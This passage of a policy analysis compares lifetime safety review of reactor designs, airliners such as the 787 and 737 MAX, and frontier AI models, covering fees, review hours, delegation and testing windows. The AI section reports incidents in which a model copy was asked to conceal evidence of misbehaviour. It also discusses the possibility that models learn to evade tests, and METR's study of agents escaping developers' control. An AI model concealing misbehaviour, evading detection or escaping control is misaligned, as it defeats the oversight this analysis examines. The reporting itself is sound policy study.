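The American count may also rise. In October 2025 the US government agreed with Westinghouse's owners to deploy at least $80 billion of new reactors, according to the trade journal NEI Magazine, which is unconnected with the institute. Lipman cites a national goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. If all ten were AP1000s and utilities finished them, the review cost would fall to $4.6 million per US reactor. Every other design in the table had the same prospect when its vendor applied, since a few more orders would have made its review cheap per reactor.

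### The fee and the price of a plant

Press reports usually put the cost of the two Vogtle reactors at about $35 billion, or $17.5 billion each. The AP1000's review fee comes to 0.16% of that. Even the $208 million figure, which divides the cost of seven reviews between two reactors, is 1.2%. These percentages leave out some inflation between 2017 and the end of construction, but the fees would still be a small share of the cost if it were included.

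Even with the applicant's own costs included, certification is a small share of a reactor's price. If Westinghouse spent eight times the review fee on preparing its application, roughly NuScale's ratio, the total would be about $250 million per reactor, or 1.4% of the price. Review fees alone can hardly explain why utilities built so few reactors. They may still matter to a small developer that has no sales and must raise the money from investors.

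Delay can cost much more. If a utility has spent $10 billion on a half-built plant and pays 7% interest, each month of delay costs $58 million, more than the whole AP1000 review. A thorough design review therefore pays for itself if it prevents one month of rework on site. The utility loses just as much if construction workers wait an extra month for the regulator to approve a change.

Certification reviews a design's drawings and calculations, so it does not protect a project from bad construction. NEI Magazine reports that as many as 40% to 80% of components failed their tests during the last stages at Vogtle. Many parts had rusted after sitting outdoors for years without proper protection. Pipes in the cooling systems vibrated so much that workers had to reinforce them, which delayed both units.

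A deep review is affordable for reactors mainly because each unit is so expensive. The certificate's 40-year term matters little, since two sales were enough to make the AP1000's fee trivial. Even if the ESBWR's certificate lasted a century, the $78.4 million it cost would be wasted if no utility ever built one.

### Designs that their vendors replaced

Vendors keep designing after they receive a certificate. The NRC certified the AP600 in December 1999, and Westinghouse applied for certification of the larger AP1000 27 months later. No utility built an AP600 in the United States. The AP600 and System 80+ certificates both expired because nobody applied to renew them in time.

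NuScale moved to a successor design even faster. The NRC's staff finished the safety review of its first design in August 2020. Six months later, the company sent the NRC a list of improvements to make before its next application, which it expected to submit in 2022. It completed that application on December 31, 2022, so the NRC already had it when the rule certifying the first design was published in January 2023.

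The first design used 50-megawatt modules, while the new one has six 77-megawatt modules, according to the NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application Review*. This time NuScale sought a standard design approval, which the agency's staff can issue without making a regulation. It received the approval in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule. No US utility had built the first design by then, and none can have started since, because in 2026 the NRC described Clinch River as the first small modular reactor in the country to be approved for construction.

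NuScale's first design was therefore its newest approved one for about 28 months, 15 times as long as the 57 days between Anthropic's recent Opus models. The certificate's 40-year term is 256 times as long as those 57 days, but that ratio is misleading for this vendor because it compares how long the law allows a design to remain on offer with how soon a developer actually replaces a model.

The reviews had some value even though the certificates expired. Engineers and regulators learned from the AP600 before they turned to the AP1000, and NuScale's second review was quicker than its first. But the money spent on the reviews bought experience with a family of designs rather than a licence to sell the same design for decades.

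### From 15 years to 40

When the NRC set up design certification in 1989, it made each certificate valid for 15 years. It expected utilities to build and run the reactors during that time, so that the vendor and the agency would have operating experience to use at renewal.

That estimate was far off for the AP1000. The NRC certified the design in 2006, and the original term would have ended in 2021, two years before the first US unit entered service, so the commission had to extend the certificate by five years. An expired certificate does not affect reactors that already have a licence, but new applicants can no longer cite it.

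In September 2025 the commission extended the certificate term from 15 years to 40, for the five certificates in force and for future ones. It argued that a renewal without new operating experience costs money and yields little new information. The AP1000's certificate now runs to 2046.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that the change would save $56.7 million over 65 years, in 2024 dollars and at a 7% discount rate, split about evenly between the agency and industry. Most of this, $50.5 million, would come in the first 20 years. For a future design whose developer applies between 2026 and 2030, the saving would be about $5.5 million, roughly a tenth of the AP1000's review cost.

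Even this modest estimate of savings may be too high, because it assumes that vendors would have renewed all five current certificates several times, and two earlier certificates expired without being renewed. It could also be too low, because it leaves out future designs. The yearly-charge formula also indicates a modest gain from the longer term, but only if sales continue throughout.

Two of the four public submissions opposed the change. One commenter worried that safety technology, such as protection against earthquakes, would become obsolete. The other, an anonymous commenter, argued that renewals give the NRC regular opportunities to require improvements, but that issue finality limits its power to do so between renewals. This commenter also objected that the agency had no experience with certificates lasting close to 40 years.

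The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that it can still change a certified design at any time. It can do so on any ground that would let it require changes at renewal, and any member of the public can petition for a change. The commission pointed out that Westinghouse had amended the AP1000 in 2011, in the middle of the design's term, to meet new rules on aircraft crashes.

That answers the legal objection well, but the practical point less completely. A renewal requires the vendor and the agency to look at the design again by a certain date, whereas with a longer term, somebody has to notice a problem and start the process. The agency's aircraft example is also weaker now, because the NRC has since given the aircraft-impact requirements a conditional expiry date in response to a presidential order on deregulation, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

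A long term can also leave the certified design different from the reactors actually built. The NRC approved nearly 200 amendments to the licences of the two Vogtle units while the utility was building and starting them up, according to *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026). Many of the changes departed from the certified design. A utility that cites the old version may have to ask for the same changes again, and the NRC may have to review them again, which is the repetition that certification should prevent.

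Westinghouse wanted to update and renew the certificate at the same time, but under the 40-year rule it could not apply for renewal until 2043. It asked for an exemption in April 2026, only seven months after the rule took effect, and the NRC granted it. Without the rule, the certificate's extended term would have ended in 2026 anyway. The right time to revisit this design was after utilities had built and run it, and nobody setting a 15-year or 40-year term could have predicted when that would be.

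In October 2026 the NRC issued a rule that updated the AP1000's design document and extended the certificate to 2066. It withdrew the rule on December 4 after receiving an adverse comment, as EconoTimes' *US nuclear regulator withdraws AP1000 certification renewal rule* reports. The NRC may still adopt the update after responding to the comment. Until it does, the 2046 expiry date presumably stands.

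For the next two decades, a utility can cite the AP1000 with some confidence that the NRC will not reopen its basic design without good reason. But utilities may not order any, and Westinghouse may replace the design before they do. For now, the certified design also differs in many details from the two reactors running at Vogtle.

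## Aircraft types: one certificate, many aircraft and decades of changes

US utilities have completed only two reactors to a certified design. Boeing had delivered 1,322 of its 787 airliners by the end of September 2026, all under a type certificate issued in 2011. Spread over that many aircraft, the original review costs very little per unit. But manufacturers keep changing an aircraft type for as long as they build it, and each change raises the question of how much of the earlier review still holds.

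### What the 787's certification took

Boeing applied for the certificate on March 28, 2003, and received it in August 2011, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Production of Boeing 787 Dreamliner* (2011). FAA technical experts logged more than 200,000 hours on the project. That is about 100 staff-years, or 12 people working full time for the whole period.

Dividing the hours by deliveries to date gives 151 hours per aircraft, roughly a month of one person's work. In January 2013, with 50 aircraft in service, the average was 4,000 hours. The average will fall to 80 hours if Boeing builds all 2,504 aircraft ordered.

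At an assumed $300 an hour, the FAA's work cost $60 million, about as much as the review of the AP1000 reactor. That comes to about $45,000 per aircraft, compared with $27.7 million per completed US reactor.

These averages are somewhat too low because they leave out later reviews. Only 400 of the delivered aircraft are 787-8s, the version that the FAA approved in 2011. The others are the longer 787-9 and 787-10, which needed their own approvals. Boeing's *15 years on, the 787 Dreamliner continues to lead* (2026) reports that the FAA also cleared higher take-off weights for both in 2026.

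The later versions could still reuse much of the first review. *Aviation Safety* (2011), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the "special conditions" that the FAA writes when its standards do not fit a novel feature. The FAA wrote 15 for the Boeing 787, five of them for the fuselage and wings, which are mostly carbon-fibre composite. The fire standard, for example, covered only the insulation inside a fuselage, because its drafters had assumed an aluminium skin. Boeing therefore had to develop a test to show that a composite skin would not spread flames. The same conditions apply to later versions with the same features, so the FAA does not have to work them out again.

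Foreign regulators could also rely on the review. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the American certificate on the day the FAA issued it. EASA had added some requirements of its own, but in some cases it let the FAA check that Boeing met them. Boeing also applied for validation in Japan, Canada and China. A US certificate helps a reactor vendor less abroad.

The review took more than eight years, but it delayed the aircraft by much less than that. Boeing launched the 787 programme in April 2004, a year after applying, and planned to start deliveries in 2008. The aircraft did not fly until December 2009, and Boeing asked the FAA four times to extend its application because of its own development and production problems. Certification flight tests then ran for about 16 months, and Boeing would have needed many of those flights anyway to check that the aircraft worked. Boeing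 delivered the first 787 a month after receiving the certificate.

### The manufacturer's share of the work

FAA hours are only a small part of the total effort. For the aircraft's structure alone, Boeing wrote 13 certification plans and had to submit 904 items for FAA approval. Boeing's six test aircraft had flown more than 4,645 hours by the time the FAA issued the certificate, and FAA crews flew about a quarter of those hours.

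The full cost of certifying an airliner is hard to establish, because a manufacturer needs many of the same tests and calculations to design a working aircraft. Boeing's annual report for 2025 lists $2.2 billion of research and development on commercial aircraft, without separating certification from design. As a rough guess, suppose Boeing and its suppliers spent 20 hours on certifying the 787 for every FAA hour, at the same $300 an hour. The total would be $1.26 billion, or about $950,000 for each aircraft delivered so far. That is less than 1% of the aircraft's price, which is well over $100 million. The total is also about 4% of the 787 programme's cost up to the first delivery, which press estimates put at $32 billion. Even if the true cost of certification were several times higher than this guess, it would not be a large part of the price.

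Company employees also make many of the findings that legally belong to the regulator. US law lets the FAA delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified people outside the agency. Under Organization Designation Authorization, it can give that authority to a unit within a manufacturer. The unit's engineers are still paid by the company, but they check designs and test reports against the regulations and approve them on the FAA's behalf. The FAA decides which findings to keep for itself, and one of its offices oversees the unit.

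Most aviation authorities delegate work in some form. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, accepts the practice because it gives regulators access to expertise they lack. In the panel's view, extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe, provided the regulator stays closely involved.

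In Europe, a company that designs airliners normally needs a design organisation approval. Before granting one, EASA examines how the company designs aircraft and checks its own work, including whether an engineer independent of the original designer verifies that each part meets the standards. An approved company can then approve minor changes itself. For major changes and new types, EASA chooses which of the company's demonstrations to examine based on risk and accepts the company's declaration for the rest. The company acts in its own name, whereas Boeing's designated engineers act for the FAA. Because the approval covers the organisation, the company can spread its cost over every aircraft it designs.

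### When a changed aircraft can keep old standards

A manufacturer that modifies an existing type can usually apply for an amended type certificate. The FAA then concentrates on the changes and accepts its earlier findings for the rest of the aircraft. Because safety standards have usually become stricter since the original certificate, the FAA and the manufacturer first have to settle which version of each standard applies. They do this under what the FAA calls the Changed Product Rule:

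1. The FAA decides whether the changes are so extensive that it needs to investigate practically the whole design again. If they are, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate and meet current standards throughout.
2. If they are not, the manufacturer starts from the standards in force on the date of its application. It must show that the changed parts meet them, along with any other parts that the change affects.
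3. The manufacturer can ask to use an older version of a standard, as far back as the version that applies to the existing aircraft. It must show that the change is not significant, that the change does not affect the part in question, or that meeting the current standard would be impractical or add little to safety.
4. If the standards do not adequately cover a novel feature, the FAA adds special conditions.

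A change is significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA and the manufacturer negotiate over such terms. Several FAA officials complained to the international panel that the guidance was vague, and they disagreed about how to apply it.

Without the exceptions, fitting a better engine could mean redesigning the whole aircraft. A manufacturer might then keep selling the old version, and passengers would lose any safety improvements the new one offered. But a series of individually reasonable exceptions can leave a new aircraft with a great deal of old design.

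The Boeing 737 is the best-known example. The FAA first certified it in 1967 and has amended the certificate ever since. Boeing had delivered 9,240 of them by the end of 2025, a total that appears to exclude the earliest versions. The 737 MAX, approved in March 2017, was the 12th derivative, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

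The standards that applied to the MAX ranged in date from 1967 to Boeing's application in 2012. The certificate listed exceptions for about 40 regulations. The basic architecture of the flight electronics had hardly changed. Each function still had its own computer system, only loosely linked to the others. The system that alerts pilots to faults met only parts of the latest standard.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the FAA had no criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety improvements. A type certificate never expires, so there is no renewal date at which the FAA must decide this, and a manufacturer can keep amending the certificate indefinitely.

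This saved Boeing time. The MAX took less than five years from application to approval, while the 787 took more than eight. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the MAX similar to earlier 737s, because pilots could then switch to it after a short computer course, without simulator training.

### The 737 MAX

The MAX's most important change was a pair of larger, more efficient engines. They altered the airflow around the aircraft, which put it at risk of failing the FAA's handling requirements for certain tight turns at high speed. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In test flights, the aircraft then behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to slow flight and made it much more forceful.

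MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The sensor was the same as on the previous 737 and none of the changes affected how it worked, so it fell outside the review's focus on changed and affected parts. But its readings mattered far more than before, because a false one could now make MCAS push the nose down. The international panel recommended that the FAA also examine parts that affect a change, which would have brought the sensor into the review.

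Boeing's hazard assessment classed the loss of MCAS as a minor failure, for which the FAA requires no numerical analysis. It classed another kind of MCAS failure as hazardous, with a permitted probability of one in ten million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres in which it can fly. This allowed the system itself a failure probability of up to one in 10,000. The panel objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this calculation. Multiplying by it makes even less sense for a faulty sensor, which can trigger MCAS in ordinary flight.

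Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. In one compliance test, it simulated three seconds of unwanted movement at 0.2 degrees per second, although MCAS could move the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. Nobody designed a test of how pilots would cope with an MCAS malfunction, because nobody had marked MCAS as a change that needed extra attention from specialists in human behaviour.

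Because Boeing was amending an existing certificate, it submitted many documents as revisions of older 737 papers. This scattered the description of MCAS among several files and made its danger harder to see. Boeing did not update some plans to include the low-speed function, and the FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment too late to influence the design. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that sets training requirements did not fully understand the system.

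On October 29, 2018, a MAX operated by Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. False sensor readings had led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that added a procedure to the flight manual, and MAXs kept flying. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa in very similar circumstances, killing all 157 on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

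The FAA's *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands first among the safety issues. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time they register a high angle. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020.

The official inquiries agreed on most of these facts but interpreted them differently. The international panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. FAA staff had never doubted that the MAX qualified for an amended certificate. The panel thought the process adequately addressed individual changes, but not their combined effects or how pilots would respond to them.

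The panel also criticized the FAA's supervision of the delegated work. The agency had delegated a high percentage of the findings to Boeing's unit, while its own oversight office had too few experienced engineers. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing had examined it properly. The panel also heard of undue pressure on Boeing engineers acting for the FAA.

The House committee's Democratic staff went further in their report, blaming a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA that had grown too close to the company. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX had complied with the regulations. The staff took this as evidence that the regulations were flawed, since two compliant aircraft had crashed within five months.

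A special committee appointed by the Department of Transportation was less critical, concluding in January 2020 that a completely new certification would not have produced a safer aircraft. For MCAS, that is plausible. A new type certificate would have required a more modern alerting system and a fresh look at the sensor, but reviewers with the same scattered and outdated documents could still have missed the danger. A review limited to the changes might have caught it if Boeing had described the final version of MCAS clearly and the FAA had traced everything the software depended on. The MAX is therefore strong evidence against letting the applicant decide what a change affects without an independent check, but weaker evidence against change-only review in general.

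Congress kept both delegation and amended certificates when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law instead tried to give the FAA better information and more control:

- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must review the assumptions about pilots' behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates findings on that feature.
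- The FAA approves the individual company engineers who act on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with their work face penalties.
- The FAA must reconsider the Changed Product Rule together with other countries' regulators.

The law also barred the FAA from approving airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. That deadline threatened the 737-7 and 737-10, two versions of the MAX that Boeing had not finished certifying. Congress exempted them just before the deadline, on condition that Boeing add safety improvements across the MAX fleet. The exemption kept the cockpits of all MAX versions alike, which has some safety benefit for pilots who move between them, but it also kept the old alerting system in use for longer. Amending a certificate no longer guarantees a quick review, as Boeing (2026) told investors in April that it still expected approval of both versions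 that year, more than nine years after the first MAX.

### How experience corrects the first review

The FAA continues to oversee an aircraft type after approving it. Airlines and manufacturers report defects, and if the agency finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive. This is an order to correct the problem, for example by inspecting a part, replacing it or changing a procedure. In an emergency, the FAA can use a directive to ground a whole fleet.

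It did so with the 787 in January 2013. A lithium-ion battery caught fire on a parked aircraft in Boston, and nine days later another battery began to smoke during a flight in Japan. Boeing had estimated during certification that a battery would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, so Boeing's estimate implied about 0.01 such events. The National Transportation Safety Board later faulted Boeing for not designing the battery to withstand the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell, and the FAA for missing this during certification. In April 2013 the FAA approved a redesigned battery inside a protective steel box, and airlines resumed flights.

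Even 200,000 hours of expert work had thus left a serious fault undiscovered. The FAA also decided to re-examine the aircraft more broadly, as the U.S. Department of Transportation's *FAA Will Review Boeing 787 Design and Production* announced in January 2013. After six months of work, the Boeing 787–8 Critical Systems Review Team concluded in its *Boeing 787–8 Design, Certification, and Manufacturing Systems Review* (2014) that the 787 had a sound design and met its intended level of safety. However, the team consisted of FAA and Boeing experts, so the two organisations responsible for the original certification were largely judging their own work.

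Its detailed findings are more useful than its verdict. In some cases, Boeing or its suppliers had put a familiar component to a new use, assumed that earlier experience had proved it safe, and then discovered weaknesses in service. The same kind of assumption later kept the MAX's sensor from being examined more closely. The team also found a fault introduced by a small improvement to an approved design. Some of the fuel-tank access doors in the wings must resist impacts, and the original design made it impossible to fit an ordinary door in those places. When engineers revised the doors, they removed the feature that prevented this mistake.

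Regulators also oversee the factory for as long as production continues. In January 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit came off a 737-9 in flight. The FAA investigated Boeing's quality control and imposed additional restrictions. In October 2025, it allowed the company to raise 737 production to 42 a month.

A long production run gives the manufacturer time to build corrections into most of the aircraft it will ever sell. Only 50 Boeing 787s were in service when the battery problem appeared, so 96% of deliveries to date came later. Boeing had delivered 387 MAX aircraft before the grounding, about 15% of the total to date. The 787 had carried passengers for almost 15 months when the FAA grounded it, and the MAX for 22 months, whereas a frontier AI model may now have a successor within two months.

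Experience also prevents more harm when the regulator acts on it quickly. The MAX kept flying for the 132 days between its two fatal crashes, although the first had exposed the fault in MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA reconsider how it assesses risk and issues interim directives after a fatal accident.

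## Frontier models: how long they last and what their review takes

The 787 had carried passengers for almost 15 months when its battery fault came to light. Anthropic shut down Claude Opus 4.1, one of its frontier models, sooner than that, after 12 months. It had been the newest Opus model for less than four of them. Anthropic still keeps the weights and could run the model again. A safety review of Opus 4.1 might therefore have been useful for four months, a year or much longer, depending on which period counts as the model's life.

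### Time as newest model

For each active model, Anthropic lists a date before which it will not retire the model. These dates seem to fall exactly a year after release. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, launched on February 5, 2026, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and Anthropic will not retire it before February 5, 2027. If the other models follow the same rule, the next four Opus models came out on April 16, May 28, July 24 and September 22, 2026. The gaps between the five releases are 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, an average of 57.

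Four gaps are a small sample. By December 5, the September model, Opus 5.5, had already led the line for 74 days, longer than any of the four models before it, and Opus 4.1 led for 111 days in 2025. "About two months" fairly describes the recent pace, but a regulator could not plan on exactly 57 days.

The figure also depends on which models count as successors. By the same method, the gaps in Anthropic's other lines were 84 and 69 days for Fable and 133 and 90 days for Sonnet. Across all its lines, the company released models on at least 12 dates between February 5 and November 9, or one every 25 days on average. An authority that reviewed only the Opus line would receive an application every two months, while one that reviewed every line would receive one every three or four weeks.

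### Service life

Customers can keep using a model after its successor arrives. The shutdown dates in Anthropic's list and in OpenAI's *Deprecations* give quite varied service lives:

| Model | Released | Shutdown date | Service life |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | February 2025 | July 14, 2025 | Under 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months |
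| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | June 13, 2023 | October 23, 2026 | 40 months |

GPT-4.5 is a special case because OpenAI offered it only as a preview, and it may withdraw previews with as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its main models, and Anthropic gives at least 60 days. Models don't wear out as aircraft do, but Anthropic says it retires them to free computing capacity for new ones.

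Service lives are much longer than release intervals, so several generations are in use at once. With a new model every 57 days and a service life of 12 months, about six Opus models should be in use at any time. On December 5 there were six, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5. Anthropic has to monitor all of them, though it can presumably use many of the same tools for each.

Correction after release is also more useful over the longer service life than over 57 days. If monitors need 30 days to find a fault, withdrawing the model can prevent at most 47% of its use when every customer switches after 57 days, but up to 92% when use stays steady for 12 months. Most models probably fall between these cases, since many customers switch early. OpenAI reserves the right to shorten its notice periods if a safety concern requires it, which is the closest equivalent to grounding an aircraft in an emergency.

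### What remains after shutdown

A model can stay in use after its developer's shutdown date. Amazon and Google offer Claude models on their own platforms and set their own retirement dates there. OpenAI may let some customers keep using a model it has shut down for everyone else if they pay for dedicated computing capacity.

The weights can last much longer. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. If it does, someone will have to decide whether a review done years earlier still holds, given what people have since learned about misusing such models. Until then, the company has to protect the stored weights from theft.

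Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in the first week of December 2026. If Amazon discovers a serious fault, it can warn users and publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one. A regulator could not ground the model as it can an aircraft type, because nobody could enforce the order on thousands of private computers. The review before release is therefore the last one that can stop the model from spreading.

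### How developers review their own models

The company that builds a new model does most of the review itself. It tests what the model can do and how it behaves, adjusts the safeguards, and usually publishes a summary called a system card when it releases the model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* bases the company's risk assessments on tests of the model, outside research, expert advice, monitoring of models already on the market and investigations of serious incidents. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Its method for assessing harmful manipulation is still at an early stage.

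OpenAI reviews a model before its own staff may use it and again before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different protections for each stage: isolated computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during staff use, and defences against large-scale misuse after release. A model can do damage before release, and service life leaves out this period because it starts at release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

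OpenAI wants to start the review even earlier. Its September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It doubts that they can easily become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has analysed. If developers adopt the idea, the number of reviews will depend on how many models they train as well as how many they release, and some training runs never lead to a product.

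There appear to be no published figures for the staff hours or total cost of reviewing a frontier model. The closest figure is in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, which reports that safety monitoring adds 20% to the computing power OpenAI uses during development. This extra computing is recurring and grows with the amount of training. The figure excludes the work of the people who examine the finished model.

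### How long outside testers get

Developers also invite outsiders to test some models before release. They include METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. miclchen collected the testing times that developers and testers have published, among them:

| Model | Tester | Time before release |
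|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

These cases may not be typical, since nobody has disclosed how long outsiders had to review many other models. An AI model also did much of the collection's research, and the author checked only some of the entries.

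Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of the risks and test methods it covers. METR received its first version of GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before release and tested for 15 of them. The other testers in the table had between three and eight days.

Giving reviewers too little time can prevent a review. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, received a first version of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 12 days before the launch. It decided against a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. A larger fee would not have helped much at that point.

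Testing times are also a poor measure of effort, since eight days could mean the work of two people or of 50. In one of the few published headcounts, Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, reported that more than 70 of its experts took part in several weeks of attacks on GPT-5 to find weaknesses. If 70 people had each worked full time for four weeks, they would have put in 11,200 hours, about 6% of the FAA's total for the 787. The real figure could be far lower, because the experts may have worked on it only part time.

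Testers lack access as well as time. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) explained why a good test result might be misleading. OpenAI had told it about incidents inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of a model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If later models misbehave less in tests, they may be safer, or they may have learned to avoid detection. METR argued that testers cannot tell which from a traditional evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

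*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would. Those with more access typically worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence what they tested, when they tested it, and what they published. Companies also often updated their systems without letting evaluators test them again, so an accurate finding could become misleading within days or weeks, well before a successor model was released.

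For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR received more non-public information and more editorial independence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI than testers had received before. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could begin operating outside their control. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to stop. The review covered a period rather than a particular release. METR tentatively planned to repeat it late in the year, by which time Anthropic had released four more Opus models.

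In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot programme with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations, whose staff work in a secure environment on the company's premises. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of employee-like access. Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even so, assessors who stay on site could learn how the company works before a new model is ready, and would waste less of a short testing period.

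### The US government's 30 days

The US government's formal role is narrower than that of an aviation authority. The text of Executive Order 14409 in the Federal Register, which the president signed on June 2, 2026, sets out the following process:

1. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency (NSA) jointly develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
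2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The government and the developer choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out, and the developer may release the model even if the government has not finished testing. The process is voluntary, but a company that sells to federal agencies or banks may feel some pressure to take part.

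The order puts the 30 days of government access before release to the trusted partners, although press accounts such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) often describe the access as a preview before public release. If those partners then used the model for three weeks before the public got it, the government would first see it 51 days before public release. For a line like Opus, the government's first access would come about a week after the previous model came out.

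The order covers only cyber capabilities, so even a review that took the full 30 days would not examine whether a model helps people make biological weapons or deceives its users. It is also hard to tell how thorough the cyber tests are, because the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, though the agencies met their August 1 deadline (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

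The NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and the secrecy makes this a greater problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. It proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors, but acknowledges that they would add time and cost.

### Giving a model the 787's review hours

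Nobody has published how many hours a frontier model's review takes, so we use the FAA's work on the 787 for comparison. The FAA spent 200,000 hours on it, which comes to $60 million at an assumed $300 an hour. According to Forlini, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, or $137 million a day. At that rate, the company would take in $60 million in about ten and a half hours.

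Finding enough reviewers would be much harder. A full-time reviewer works about 160 hours in 30 days, so 200,000 hours of review would take 1,250 reviewers. The FAA needed the equivalent of only 12 because it had more than eight years. Doing the same work in the three working days that Britain's AI Security Institute had with Opus 4.6 would have required more than 8,000 people.

A company with OpenAI's revenue and the Opus release schedule would need 6.4 such reviews a year, which would cost $384 million, or 0.8% of its revenue, and take 640 staff-years. The authority would still need all 1,250 reviewers to finish each review in 30 days, but they would be idle for nearly half the year. They could spend that time on another company's models if the two companies never finished models at the same time. With three companies on the same schedule, an average of 1.6 reviews would be under way at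 once, so the authority would need two full teams, or 2,500 people.

Higher pay would attract some experts from elsewhere, and if an authority paid twice as much per hour, its review would still cost the company only 1.5% of its revenue a year. But people with the right skills take years to train, and Brundage and colleagues observe that most governments already struggle to recruit and keep enough of them. In the short run, time and qualified staff limit the depth of review more than money does, at least for the largest developers.

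This conclusion depends on counting only the regulator's work. If a developer had to spend 20 hours for each hour of the regulator's, as in the rough guess for Boeing, each review would cost $1.26 billion in total. A year of reviews would cost $8.1 billion, or 16% of revenue, a large expense for a company that reportedly expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year. Staff would be even scarcer, since the combined work would occupy 26,250 people for 30 days. But a developer can spread its share over the months of training, and would do some of the same testing anyway to make the model useful.

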